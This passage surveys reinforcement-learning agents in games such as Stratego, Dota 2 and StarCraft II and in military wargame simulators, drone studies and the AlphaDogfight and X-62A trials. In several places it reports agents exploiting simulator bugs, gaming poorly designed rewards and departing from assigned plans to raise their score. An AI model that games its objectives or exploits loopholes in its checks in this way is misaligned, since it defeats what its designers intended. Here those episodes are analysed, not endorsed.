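An earlier Generals.io agent, from 2025, learned first from human games and then by playing a small population of opponents with shaped rewards. Its developers reported that without shaping, self-play settled on an overly aggressive style that opponents could exploit. The 2026 agent used no shaping and beat the earlier one in 22 of 23 games, losing only when its connection failed. The two agents differ in many ways, but the comparison suggests that poor tactics can result from too little training as well as from a badly chosen reward.

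### Stratego

Stratego is slower and relies more on deception. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on their side of a 10-by-10 board, and there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. The pieces have different ranks, and a player learns an enemy piece's rank only when one of their own pieces fights it. The game usually ends when one side captures the other's flag.

Sokota and colleagues trained Ataraxos entirely through self-play. One network learned to arrange the pieces and another learned to move them, both from the results of the same games. A third, the belief network, then learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from how they had moved. This was possible because, after a self-play game, the program can look up what the hidden pieces were.

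In a real game, Ataraxos searches before each move. It first draws a set of plausible arrangements of the hidden pieces from the belief network. For each move it is considering, it then plays the game forward from those arrangements, up to 40 moves deep, with its own move network playing both sides. It averages its estimates of the resulting positions, shifts its policy towards the moves that did best, and picks a move at random according to the adjusted probabilities. In the version that played people, the search took about 1.26 seconds per move on one GPU.

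The search assumes that the opponent plays like Ataraxos, which no human does. It raised the program's rating from 2,095 to 2,218, but only because it could not depart far from the move network's original choice. When the researchers removed that limit, the rating fell to 1,733, because the search had found moves that worked only against the network's own style of play.

The main test of Ataraxos was a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and 15 Dutch ones. The program won 15 games, lost one and drew four. The researchers spread the games over three weeks so that Niemeijer could prepare between them, and they paid him extra for each win or draw. They also told him that the program would not adapt to his play. Because Ataraxos used the same networks throughout, he could study its habits and try the same trick repeatedly. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world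 champion, considered this a large handicap for the program.

Twenty games may be too few to find a subtle weakness, but Ataraxos also did well in other games. At the 2025 world championship, it won 38 of 40 demonstration games. The team also trained a version for Barrage Stratego, which has eight pieces a side and more risk and bluffing. Without search, this version beat Niemeijer 26 to 21 over 50 games, with three draws. He then played a second series against the version with search, which used opening arrangements he had already seen, and lost 31 to 14, with five draws.

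Stratego also has the best descriptions of learned tactics, because experienced players studied Ataraxos's games. They noticed that it often put its valuable pieces near the front and its flag in a back corner, which people consider hard to defend. It placed bombs, which cannot move, further forward than people usually do. Its arrangements were less predictable than people's, and its moves revealed less about which piece was which. It used some common bluffs sparingly, but also used bluffs that people consider far too risky. It saved its scouts, which can cross the board in one move, until late in the game. When it was losing, it stalled and harassed its opponent in ways that some players find rude.

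The researchers report these impressions from players without saying which player gave each one. Most concern how often Ataraxos used known tactics, and few describe new ones. They are still useful, because bluffing well is mostly a matter of bluffing at the right frequency. Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, reports the team's explanation that the more a player bluffs, the more the opponent expects it and the less effective each bluff becomes. Ataraxos had to find a workable balance by playing, and its balance differed from the conventions that strong players had developed over decades.

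The cost of such training has fallen quickly since DeepMind trained DeepNash, an earlier Stratego agent. In 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 counted games on a website that, according to Sokota and colleagues, most of the best players had already left. At the 2023 world championship it won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, including games against Niemeijer and most of the other top players it faced. Its training took 5.5 billion games and would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million at 2025 prices. Ataraxos needed 163 million games and less than $8,000. The Ataraxos team made this comparison, and the two programs have never played each other. When the team proposed a match, DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works.

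### The order in which tactics appear

The results so far describe finished agents, while a much simpler game shows how one tactic leads to another. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in an area with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Agents could push objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move. After that, the hiders received +1 at each step if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. Agents received no direct reward for using boxes or ramps.

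The teams went through six stages, each of which was an answer to the one before:

| Games played so far | New tactic |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase, and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build a shelter from boxes and lock it |
| About 100 million | Seekers bring a ramp to the shelter and jump in |
| About 110 million | Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them |
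| About 380 million | Seekers use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes too before building |

New tactics emerged at a very uneven pace. Seekers took about 75 million games to learn to counter the hiders' shelter, but hiders needed only another 10 million to learn to counter the ramp. The next advance took 270 million. During most of that time, the hiders' defence probably looked final. The researchers had expected it to be the last stage and write that the next two stages surprised them. A long period without new tactics is therefore weak evidence that none remain to be found.

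The box-riding tactic depends on a flaw in the simulated physics. Agents could push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground, so a seeker standing on a box and gripping it could move both. Hiders found other flaws, and some learned to escape from the play area behind a shield of boxes. Agents don't distinguish between using a ramp cleverly and exploiting a programming error, because both raise the reward, so a person has to watch the games to tell them apart.

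The environment also limited what the agents could discover. With randomly placed walls, all six stages appeared, even when each team had only one member. In an open area without walls, teams of varying size reached four stages and teams of one reached only two. Some hiders there learned to carry boxes as shields. During training, the critic normally received the positions of all agents and objects. When it received only what one agent could see, teams trained with the same amount of computing never got past using ramps.

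In a variant of the game, hiders had to protect food from the seekers. The researchers expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. The team calls this completely surprising. Reinforcement learning is useful to a military planner when it finds a simpler plan than people had in mind, as it did here. But the plan worked only because the rules kept the seekers from moving at the start, and a planner would have to check assumptions like that.

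### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

In 2019, two large projects applied similar methods to commercial video games with professional players. The first was *Dota 2*, in which two teams of five characters, called heroes, try to destroy a building in each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, an agent that used five copies of one network, each controlling one hero. A game took about 45 minutes and 20,000 decisions. The researchers trained the agent with PPO, mostly against itself, using hand-set rewards for winning and for progress such as collecting resources. Fixed rules made some decisions, such as what equipment to buy, and the agent could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

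In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. The developers knew that two games could not reveal much about its weaknesses, so they let the public play against it for four days. It won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games and lost to only 29 teams. The win rate includes many games that opponents gave up early, but it is still about 99 per cent without them.

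OpenAI Five's tactics changed considerably during training. At first it sought large battles involving the whole team and neglected to gather resources for later, so it either won in under 20 minutes or fell behind with no way to recover. Later it gave more resources to its strongest heroes, as human teams do, and avoided fights when it was losing. The final version still differed from human players in moving heroes around the map more often, attacking with badly wounded heroes when the risk was worth it, and using up its slow-recharging abilities sooner. Berner and colleagues base this account on comments from human players, and warn that the style is hard to analyse rigorously and probably reflects the rewards they chose.

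StarCraft II, the second game, is closer to a conventional war because each player runs an economy, builds an army and can control hundreds of units on a partly hidden map. AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human games, which by itself made it better than 84 per cent of ranked players. It then trained for 44 days in a league of opponents. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that, in its final test, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of players with each of the game's three factions.

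AlphaStar depended on human examples because good tactics in StarCraft often require long preparation that brings no benefit until it is complete. An agent that already fights well with ground units will do worse if it builds aircraft and uses them badly, so trial and error leads it back to ground units. The developers therefore rewarded some agents for following openings from human games and penalised all of them for straying too far from the imitation policy. In a smaller experiment, an agent trained without any human data reached a rating of 149, compared with 418 for the game's "very easy" built-in opponent and 1,540 for the full method.

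The developers limited how often AlphaStar could act, so that it could not win just by clicking faster than a person. Surprisingly, a looser limit made the agent weaker. They suggest that the agent may have spent its training refining its control of individual units and explored fewer strategies as a result.

Professional players disagreed about how unusual AlphaStar was. In DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), Diego Schwimer says that its strategies and style are "entirely their own" and wonders how much of the game professionals have explored. Dario Wünsch admired its judgment of when to engage and when to withdraw, but did not find its control superhuman. Grzegorz Komincz said that its strategies differed from those of human players, but that it had weaknesses a professional could spot. These quotations come from the company's own announcement, and Wünsch co-wrote the paper, so they are not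 independent assessments. The ranked games do not show how serious the weaknesses were, because AlphaStar played under an anonymous account and its opponents could not study it over many games, as Niemeijer studied Ataraxos.

### Time, computing and human help

| Agent | Training time | Scale | Human games | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generals.io agent (2026) | 7 days | 4 GPUs; about 40 billion turns | None | Win or loss |
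| Ataraxos (2026) | 7 days, plus 4 for the belief network | 16 GPUs, then 4; 163 million games | None | Win, draw or loss |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | 180 days over ten months | 480 to 1,536 GPUs to update the policy, and about as many to choose actions | None | Winning, plus hand-set rewards for progress |
| AlphaStar (2019) | 44 days | 384 of Google's machine-learning chips | Starting point, and a guide throughout | Winning, plus rewards for following human strategies |
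| Hide-and-seek (2019) | 34 hours to reach the fourth stage | 132 million games to reach the fourth stage | None | +1 or −1 at each step, depending on whether seekers can see a hider |

The training figures in the table can't be compared fairly because the games and chips differ. StarCraft II offers about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, far more than Generals.io, and a chip from 2026 does more work in a day than one from 2019. But faster chips explain only part of the drop in the resources needed for training. Ataraxos became much stronger than DeepNash at the same game, Stratego, with about a thirtieth as many training games.

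Three of the five teams helped their agents find winning play. Straka and colleagues moved the bases closer together, OpenAI Five's developers rewarded intermediate progress, and AlphaStar's developers supplied human examples. Ataraxos and the hide-and-seek agents learned without any of these aids. The choice of aid affects which tactics an agent is likely to find. Human examples keep it close to how people already play, and rewards for progress steer it towards what its designers consider progress. A curriculum, such as moving the bases closer together, influences tactics less, but it requires a version of the game that is easy enough to win by accident.

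The figures leave out much of the computing involved. The final Generals.io agent took 672 GPU-hours to train, less than a fifth of the total for the experiments its developers list. For OpenAI Five, the chips that updated the policy made up only about 30 per cent of the cost. Berner and colleagues found that processing eight times as much data at once made early learning only about 2.5 times faster. In hide-and-seek, the default batch contained 64,000 short sequences of play, and agents trained with batches of 16,000 or fewer never learned to defend against ramps.

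An agent that already plays well can adjust to new rules much faster than it learned the game. *Dota 2*'s publisher changed the game several times during OpenAI Five's training, once only eight days before the match against Team OG. OpenAI's developers transferred the old policy to each new version and continued training, a process they called surgery. When they gave the agent a new kind of action, they tried to introduce it in a small share of games at first. In one case, they let the agent make a decision that fixed rules had previously made. The agent made it badly, adapted its whole strategy to games full of such mistakes, and became much weaker.

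After the match, the team trained a new agent from scratch on the final version of the game. Training took two months and about a fifth of the computing used for the original agent, and the new agent beat the original in more than 98 per cent of games. Repeated adjustment had let the original keep up with every change to the game, but its skill had levelled off below the new agent's. An armed force that retrained one policy after every change in equipment might likewise have to choose between a quick update and waiting two months for a better policy.

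### What games have that war lacks

All five agents learned in games whose rules a computer could reproduce exactly. Straka and colleagues tested their simulator on recordings of 10,000 ranked games, and it matched the real game on every cell of the map after each of nearly 3.9 million turns. Nobody can test a battle simulator this way, because no complete record exists of what every unit in a real battle did and why it succeeded or failed.

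The simulators were also fast. The one for Generals.io can compute more than 40 million turns a second on one GPU when the players move at random. *Dota 2* was much slower, and OpenAI made up for it by running the game on tens of thousands of processors at once. Zewe suggests that the methods behind Ataraxos could one day help with decisions about military manoeuvres. Sokota and colleagues say this depends on whether someone can build a fast and accurate simulator of the problem. A more accurate simulator of ground combat has to model weather, terrain, broken equipment and frightened people in more detail, which usually makes it slower.

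Every game also ends with a result nobody disputes. Capturing the flag wins at Stratego, however many pieces the player loses. In a real battle, if a commander lost most of a battalion taking a hill, whether that was a success would depend on the hill's worth, which could depend on decisions a government had not yet made. Any reward a designer set for taking the hill would therefore be partly a guess.

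Defeat in a game does no lasting harm, and the next attempt starts from a fresh board. Ataraxos could lose tens of millions of games before it beat Niemeijer. An army has only a handful of engagements to learn from, no two of them alike, against an enemy that is also changing. Training an agent may take a week, while doctrine can take years to write, but training can't start until the simulator, the reward and the list of possible actions are ready. OpenAI's second *Dota 2* agent needed only two months of training because the team had spent the previous ten months working out how to set up the problem.

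## Experiments in military simulators and computer wargames

Learned agents have won clear victories in military simulators, but nearly always against opponents that do not learn, and mostly in a single battle they had practised thousands of times. The US Army Research Laboratory reports that its agents beat both a human player and a program built on doctrine, but Black and Darken argue that learned agents have yet to surpass people or hand-written programs in combat simulations and do worse as scenarios get larger. Much of this disagreement comes from the very different tests the two groups gave their agents.

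### The Army laboratory's artificial commander

The laboratory used Tiger Claw, a fictional battle that military experts at Fort Benning, Georgia, wrote for a captains' course. The blue force (one's own side) has tanks, armoured infantry, artillery and helicopters, and must cross a desert riverbed with only a few crossing points and destroy the red force (the enemy). Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues trained an agent to command the blue force in two simulators (*On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, 2021).

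The first was a modified version of StarCraft II. The team gave the game's units military symbols and took weapon ranges from public sources. They estimated how much damage each unit could inflict and survive, aiming for a battle that would challenge both sides. The agent earned 10 points for destroying a red unit or crossing the riverbed, and lost 10 for losing a blue unit or crossing back. Its opponent was a program with hand-written rules.

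The agent scored slightly higher in 100 test battles than a human player did in ten, and it lost fewer units. This is weak evidence about how the agent compares with people in general, because there was only one player, and Goecks and colleagues do not describe that player's skill or military experience. They had also changed blue's units so that none would attack or return fire without an order, which probably hampered a person using a mouse more than it hampered a program.

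Training was slow. The simulator ran 12,800 battles a day, or 8 million steps, and the team writes that its agents needed more than 40 million steps to perform well, which is about five days. (For the agent in this comparison, they give a figure of only 8,000 battles.)

The second simulator, OpSim, is a planning tool that connects to the Army's command software. The agent gained 1 point for each enemy unit destroyed and half a point for each one damaged, and lost the same amounts when its own units were destroyed or damaged. It also lost a small amount at every step for its distance from the goal. The agent was compared with a set of rules that military experts had based on doctrine, according to Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues (2021) in *First-Year Report of ARL Director's Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)*.

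After 212,000 simulated battles in 44 hours, the agent did far better than the doctrinal rules. Over 100 test battles, blue's average losses fell from about 4 units to 0.4, and red's rose from 5.4 to 8.4. The agent sent only its tank and infantry companies to fight and kept more vulnerable units away from the enemy. This tactic would be familiar to any officer, and Goecks and colleagues do not explain why the rules did so much worse.

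The size of the gain is also uncertain. The researchers tested the version of the policy that had earned blue its highest average reward during training, and they do not say who commanded red in the tests. If red was still learning, blue's reward may have peaked partly because red was playing poorly at the time.

In early experiments, an agent found an error in the simulator that let armoured vehicles cross impassable terrain. The researchers discovered such tricks only when they examined a policy after training. In a battle to reach a few crossing points, an error like that can make an otherwise hopeless plan succeed. They also warn that agents will sacrifice units whenever the final score justifies it. A larger penalty for losses discourages this but is hard to balance against the other goals.

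### Red Force Response

The next project trained the enemy instead. *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, by Chance, Pender and colleagues, describes Red Force Response, a tool that searches for ways the enemy might defeat a planner's chosen course of action (a candidate plan for a mission). The engineering firm Frazer-Nash built it for a project of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

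Their first scenario ran in *Command: Modern Operations*, the successor to the commercial wargame that Goodman and colleagues examined. Red had a frigate, six F-35C aircraft and four howitzers to defend a stretch of coast against blue's frigate and two groups of tanks. Blue followed the same plan every time and would take the territory within an hour if red did nothing.

Red earned 0.5 points for moving a unit and 5 for attacking. It earned 100 points for winning, plus one for each time step remaining from a limit of 10,800. The researchers also tried a *curiosity* reward, in which a second network predicts what will happen next and the agent earns more when the prediction is wrong. This draws the agent towards situations it has not explored.

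With both ordinary and curiosity rewards, red won 85 per cent of 500 test games after about 35 hours of training and testing. It outperformed a version with only the ordinary rewards by 18 per cent and one with only curiosity by 14 per cent. The curiosity-only version, which received nothing for winning, therefore did better than the ordinary-reward version, which received a large bonus for it. Blue's fixed plan may have been easy to stop, and the researchers report no human or scripted result for comparison.

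The second scenario was larger, with about 20 units on each side. Red had to stop blue's armoured vehicles from capturing two bridges, and its aircraft first had to get past six surface-to-air missile systems. The researchers ran it in RET, a simpler simulator that Frazer-Nash had developed. Red earned a point for each unit it destroyed and another for destroying all of blue's armour, and received a small penalty for every step it took. After 17,587 simulated campaigns, it won 91 per cent of its tests, compared with 27 per cent for a plan written by a person. Training and testing together took about 16 hours on one rented computer with a single GPU.

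Chance and colleagues replayed the campaigns and mapped where each unit spent its time. Red's fighters gathered in the south-west, where they could intercept an aircraft on its way to attack red's satellite ground station. While the station survived, red kept receiving reports of blue's positions. The aircraft specialised for attacking air defences waited at the edge of missile range until all of them could strike together, and the bombers followed. The researchers warn that a real commander might reject these risks.

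Some of this may depend on the simulator, RET, not modelling fuel, which lets aircraft wait for one another without running low. The "human" baseline is also weaker than its name suggests, because it is a written plan and, unlike a person playing the game, cannot adjust when something goes wrong.

### Hierarchies and hybrids

Black and Darken ran their experiments in Atlatl, their own simple simulation on a map of hexagons. In the earlier of two experiments, described in *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* (2024), each side had two to four units and every game began from the same position. After 2 million training steps, an agent that observed the whole board averaged 1,096 points over 1,000 games, and one that observed only the area around the unit it was moving averaged 1,071. Both outscored the hand-written scripted agent, which averaged 814.

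The results reversed in Black and Darken's 2025 experiment. Each side now had six or nine units, and training cycled through ten randomly generated scenarios. They compared three agents, each playing against the scripted one: the script itself, a learned policy that chose every action of every unit, and their hybrid, in which a learned manager directs scripted units. They trained five versions of each learned agent for 10 million steps and tested each in 100,000 games.

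| Agent | Average score | Range over five versions |
|---|---|---|
| Script | −1 | −117 to 263 |
| Learned policy for every unit | −603 | −1,051 to −334 |
| Hybrid | 490 | 13 to 692 |

The hybrid beat the script in all five cases, though in one case by a much smaller margin. Its manager has fewer options to compare and receives a reward only when its surviving units have reached the area it chose for them. Each reward can therefore be traced to one decision, which makes credit assignment easier. However, the tests reused the random seeds from training, so they do not show how the hybrid would do in unfamiliar scenarios.

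The 2024 paper describes another way to combine scripts and learning. The agent has several policies, some scripted and some learned. Before each action, a separate network for each policy predicts the final score if blue followed that policy for the rest of the game, and the agent uses the policy with the highest predicted score. This improved on the best single policy by 62.6 per cent. Adding policies that were poor overall still helped, probably because each was good in a few situations.

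*Advancing Military Decision Support* (Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues, 2025) describes ReLeGSim, a simulation in which an agent commands a battalion's companies as they attack or defend a target area. The team, from Airbus and the German armed forces, first tried to copy the military chain of command by using learned policies at more than one level, but the lower-level units struggled to obey orders while also making the best of their own situation. Black and Darken's hybrid avoids this conflict because its lower level consists of scripts, which aren't trained to maximize rewards of their own.

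Möbius and colleagues settled on a single agent that picked a company, then an action, then a destination or target. It earned small rewards for approaching the target area and a large reward for capturing it, the size of which depended on how many of its units survived. Training had 14 levels. The first had one attacker and no defenders, and later levels had up to seven units a side. Reaching the last level took 12 days on one GPU and 60 processors.

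The purpose was to test plans, so the agent had to follow the plan it was given. The team first added rewards for staying near the assigned route. The reward code grew to more than 200 lines, the rewards had conflicting goals, and the agent still departed from the plan to raise its score. The team then removed every action that would break the plan from the agent's options. This worked better, but it also prevents the agent from finding good tactics that require leaving the route. In other parts of the project, people guide training by having rule-based agents demonstrate established tactics to the learner.

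The team reports success rates and losses at each difficulty level but does not compare the agent with a person or a script. ReLeGSim is therefore good evidence of how long such training takes, but weak evidence that the training produces better tactics than officers would.

### Drone teams and swarms

The smallest of these simulations, in *From Rules to Reasoning* (Straford, Reliford and Milligan, 2026), is a game of capture the flag between two teams of three drones on a grid of 20 by 15 cells. The grid has 15 obstacles, which change position before each game. A drone can hit a target up to two cells away, and four hits destroy it. The agents learned with PPO and a network that remembers earlier steps, and the paper compares them with rule-based drones.

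Straford and colleagues write that the trained drones captured the flag more often, survived longer and learned to advance together, retreat when necessary and divide up tasks. They give no win rates or training times, so readers cannot judge how large the improvement was. The scoring may have shaped the tactics. Each hit earned 125 points of reward (5 for each of its 25 points of damage), while destroying a drone added only 50.

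The German GhostPlay project is unusual because both sides learn. Whenever the attackers or the defenders find a policy that works, the other side trains to counter it. *Are You REDy* (2026), an account from inside the project, describes a study with the German Army of drones attacking a target protected by anti-aircraft guns. The simulation reproduced terrain and buildings in Bavaria in detail as fine as 10 centimetres, and ran about 1.8 million scenarios in three and a half weeks on a cluster of 200 computers.

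A swarm flying slowly at low altitude succeeded in four of ten missions against an automated gun system, and a swarm whose drones also coordinated succeeded in eight. Coordination cut the number of drones needed against a human-operated gun from about seven to four. In another scenario, small drones could not reach a radar on a tall mast without heavy losses, so they learned to leave it to larger missiles. It is too early to tell whether this cooperation would work in combat, according to the article. The results are promising because the defenders could adapt, but the findings come from the people who built the system.

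### Scale, opponent or baseline?

The main experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect the result:

| Experiment | Learner's units | Starting situations | Opponent | Result and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goecks and colleagues, StarCraft II | Brigade-scale force | One battle | Rule-based program | Slightly better than one human player |
| Goecks and colleagues, OpSim | Same battle | One battle | Not stated | Losses of 0.4 units, against about 4 for doctrinal rules |
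| Chance and colleagues, *Command* | 11 | One battle | Fixed plan | 85% wins; no outside comparison |
| Chance and colleagues, RET | About 20 | One battle | Does not learn | 91% wins, against 27% for a written plan |
| Black and Darken, 2024 | 2 to 4 | One | Script | 1,096 points, against 814 for the script |
| Black and Darken, 2025, every unit learned | 6 or 9 | Ten per version | Script | −603 points, against −1 for the script |
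| Black and Darken, 2025, hybrid | 6 or 9 | Ten per version | Script | 490 points, against −1 for the script |

The variety of situations an agent has to learn explains the pattern better than the number of units alone. The agent in RET commanded about 20 units and won easily, while the fully learned agent in Atlatl failed with nine or fewer. The agents that beat their baselines without a script had all practised the battle used to test them, but the one that failed had to learn ten battles at once. Black and Darken increased the number of units and the number of situations together, so their results cannot separate the two effects. A test with nine units and one fixed starting position would help to separate them.

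The amount of computing also affected the results. Black and Darken stopped training at 10 million steps, when all their agents were still improving. The RET agent trained for 40 million steps, and Goecks and colleagues needed more than that in StarCraft II. More training might have narrowed the gap in Atlatl, but the hybrid beat the script within the same 10 million steps, so the way the designers divided up the problem mattered too.

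Differences between the opponents explain less about the results, because few opponents could learn, whatever the outcome. An agent can beat an opponent that doesn't learn by finding one weakness and exploiting it in every game. Tests against changed opponents can show whether the agent has learned anything more general.

Whether an agent outperforms people depends mostly on the baseline. Goecks and colleagues compared their agent with one player, and Chance and colleagues compared theirs with a written plan. Goecks and colleagues also mention another team's air-defence experiment, in which a learned agent won more often than human experts, but the attackers followed fixed or random routes. None of this contradicts Black and Darken's narrower claim in 2024 that no agent had been shown to *generally* outperform people in wargaming. Nobody has yet run a serious contest between an agent and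 skilled officers in most of these simulators.

Black and Darken's claim that performance falls in larger scenarios also rests on a narrow base. They cite six works for it, including a thesis by Cannon and Goericke, *Using Convolution Neural Networks to Develop Robust Combat Behaviors Through Reinforcement Learning*. All six come from the Naval Postgraduate School or have Black or Darken as an author. Larger scenarios are harder because more units multiply the possible actions, but the evidence for how quickly this prevents agents from learning comes largely from one group.

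According to a summary by Goecks and colleagues, Walsh and colleagues at the RAND Corporation rated ten games and ten military command tasks on features such as pace, complexity and the availability of data. They concluded that the real tasks differ greatly from most games used to develop AI, mainly because games have fixed, clear rules that agents can exploit. A simulator with one prepared battle also has such rules, even if its tanks are realistic.

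### AGAMOTTO: six hours to find a plan

The agents above practised for 16 hours to several weeks in battles that researchers had prepared. A squad leader may have only a few hours between receiving an order and moving out. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning could find a plan in that time. Corbett, of the US Military Academy at West Point, set a limit of six hours on a desktop computer costing $4,000 to $5,000.

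AGAMOTTO is a prototype that takes positions and routes from a map application already widely used in the military and recreates them in a simulator called RIDE. It can replay a leader's own plan, which could help estimate how long a move will take or where shooting will start. It can also train an agent to find a new plan. In the test, a squad of about ten soldiers had orders to destroy an enemy squad of the same size in a mock village at the Army's National Training Center in California.

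The agent received only its own coordinates and the expected position of the enemy. The soldiers moved in a fixed formation and could not take cover in buildings. To save time, the simulator ran at 50 times normal speed, so the longest run gave the squad about 190 hours of simulated experience. Corbett trained the agent five times, changing one setting in each run after the first:

| Run | Hours | Average reward | Enemy killed per episode | Own losses per episode |
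|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 3.8 | 7.75 | 0 | 0 |
| No curiosity reward | 2.6 | 8.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Smaller learning steps | 3.5 | 1.77 | 0 | 1 |
| Shorter planning horizon | 3.5 | 8.66 | 0 | 0 |
| No rewards or penalties for casualties | 3.5 | 2.04 | 1 | 0.5 |

Every run finished within the limit, but none produced a successful attack. In the three runs with the highest rewards, nobody on either side died. Corbett attributes these results to training settling on a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change improves even though a much better one exists.

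The reward table suggests why that policy was so attractive. Destroying the enemy squad earned 5 points, plus 0.45 for each soldier killed. Moving closer to the enemy earned 0.002 per decision, and an episode could last 5,000 steps. The most the squad could earn from each was therefore:

Destroying ten enemies without loss: 5 + 10 × 0.45 = 9.5

Approaching for a whole episode: 5,000 × 0.002 = 10

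This comparison is an inference from the published numbers, and Corbett does not make it. It holds only if the squad made a decision at every step. Corbett does not give the interval between decisions, but the results imply that, if it was regular, it was one step. With no enemy killed, approaching was the only listed way to gain points, so an average of 8.66 required at least 4,330 rewarded decisions per episode. A squad that decided at every second step could have made only 2,500, worth 5 points. This reasoning assumes that the column for enemies killed counts soldiers. If it counts whole squads, a few individual kills could have supplied some of the points.

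The two totals also overlap, because a squad earns points for approaching on its way to a fight. If it spent 500 steps closing in and then won without loss, it would earn 1 + 9.5 = 10.5, slightly more than it could by approaching forever. Under this reward table, avoiding battle is almost as good as a perfect victory, and much safer. Each soldier's death deducted 0.5 points, enough to cancel the small advantage of winning, and losing the whole squad deducted 10. An untrained agent loses many fights before it wins one, so it could easily learn to avoid fighting before it learns to win.

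Discounting made a distant victory count for even less. Corbett set γ to 0.99, so 9.5 points that lay 1,000 steps ahead were worth 9.5 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0004. A single step towards the enemy earned 0.002, about five times as much. The penalty for a step away was only 0.0008, so a squad could step forward and back indefinitely and gain 0.0012 each time. Corbett does not describe the squad's route, so it is unclear whether this happened.

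The last run fits this explanation. Corbett removed the rewards and penalties for casualties, leaving those for distance, collisions and the end of the episode, and the squad began to fight. On average, it killed one enemy and lost 0.5 soldiers per episode. Without a penalty for each death, the agent may have explored contact with the enemy more readily, but one run is not enough to establish that.

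Corbett proposes starting from the leader's plan and letting the agent improve it. One candidate method gives more weight to actions that the critic rates highly, including those in the leader's example, while still maximising the mission rewards. Corbett has not yet tested it. A good example might show the agent how to win, but if the rewards still favour avoiding the fight, training could lead it back to doing so. A quicker first test would be to reward the squad for each metre it moves closer and deduct the same amount for each metre it retreats. Its total reward for approaching would then depend only on how much closer it got, however long it took. Another run would take less than four hours.

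## Trials against human opponents and in real aircraft

In the best-known contest between a learned agent and a trained fighter pilot, held in 2020, the agent won 5–0, but the contest took place in a simulator under conditions that favoured the agent. Since then, developers have put learned agents into real fighters and begun testing them at missile range. These flights are better evidence that a learned policy can work outside its simulator, but the organisers have published little about who won.

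### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2019 and 2020. Eight teams built agents to fly a simulated F-16 against one other F-16, using only the gun. After two practice rounds, the agents fought one another in a tournament in August 2020, and the winner then flew five fights against an experienced F-16 pilot. The pilot sat in a simulator seat and wore a virtual-reality headset.

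Heron Systems, a small American company, had trained the winning agent by reinforcement learning. The agent won all five fights against the pilot. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an article from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited air power centre, the pilot lost more quickly than the agent's earlier machine opponents had.

An agent evenly matched with the pilot would win five fights in a row about one time in 32, so the result is good evidence that this agent was better than this pilot in this simulator. It does not show how much better, because an agent that wins only 55 per cent of its fights would still win five in a row about one time in 20.

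The agent won largely through head-on gun attacks. In a dogfight, a pilot usually tries to turn in behind the enemy, where they can shoot without being shot at. Heron's agent often fired much earlier, while the two aircraft were still flying towards each other. The target is then in the gunsight for only a second or two, so the shot requires very fine aim, and the aircraft may collide. US Air Force training rules forbid head-on gun attacks because of the collision risk, so pilots get little practice at making them or defending against them. The agent did not have to follow this rule, and collisions during its training destroyed only simulated aircraft.

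This makes the tactic hard to judge. An enemy in wartime would not have to obey American training rules either, so the contest may have exposed a gap in pilot training. But an air force that wanted to keep its aircraft would penalize collisions more heavily than the simulator did, and an agent trained with that penalty might have learned to fight differently.

The simulator also gave the agent the exact position, speed and direction of the other aircraft at every moment, even when a pilot would have lost sight of it. The human had to find the opponent by turning their head and judge its movement by eye. In a real fight, an agent would have to rely on radar and other sensors, which have errors and blind spots.

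During the contest, the pilot said that the standard things fighter pilots do were not working. In the last fight, the pilot tried a different approach and survived longer, but still lost. A longer series might have shown whether people could learn to beat the agent. Pim Niemeijer, for example, had 20 games in which to learn to beat an agent at Stratego. JAPCC also questions how the contest would have gone at long range, where deception and electronic warfare matter more.

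### The X-62A flights

DARPA next tested learned agents in a real aircraft, the X-62A, under its Air Combat Evolution programme. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force had modified so that a computer could fly it and make it handle like other aircraft. Safety pilots sat in the cockpit and could take over at any time.

Between December 2022 and September 2023, the team flew 21 test flights from Edwards Air Force Base in California and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. Engineers were evidently revising the system constantly, but the number of changed lines does not measure how often its tactics changed. Retraining a policy can replace all of its tactics without any change to the code, and many code changes are unrelated to tactics.

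In September 2023 the X-62A flew its first dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. It started in defensive positions, then moved to offensive ones, and finally met the F-16 nose to nose. DARPA said the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their combined speed, they could have covered that distance in just over a second. The safety pilots did not have to switch the agent off during the dogfights. This is encouraging for safety but does not show that the agent fought well, and DARPA did not publish who won.

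The following spring, Fortune (2024) reported that some versions of the software were already beating human pilots in air-to-air combat, and that there had been only about two dozen similar flights since the first dogfight. It gave no scores, starting positions or count of the versions that had lost, so readers cannot compare the result with the 5–0 result of 2020.

Fortune also described the programs as learning quickly from each engagement. Most of that learning probably took place on the ground, because two dozen flights can provide only a few hours of dogfighting and agents of this kind usually need years of simulated experience. Flights are more useful for showing engineers where the simulator is wrong, so that they can correct it and retrain the policy.

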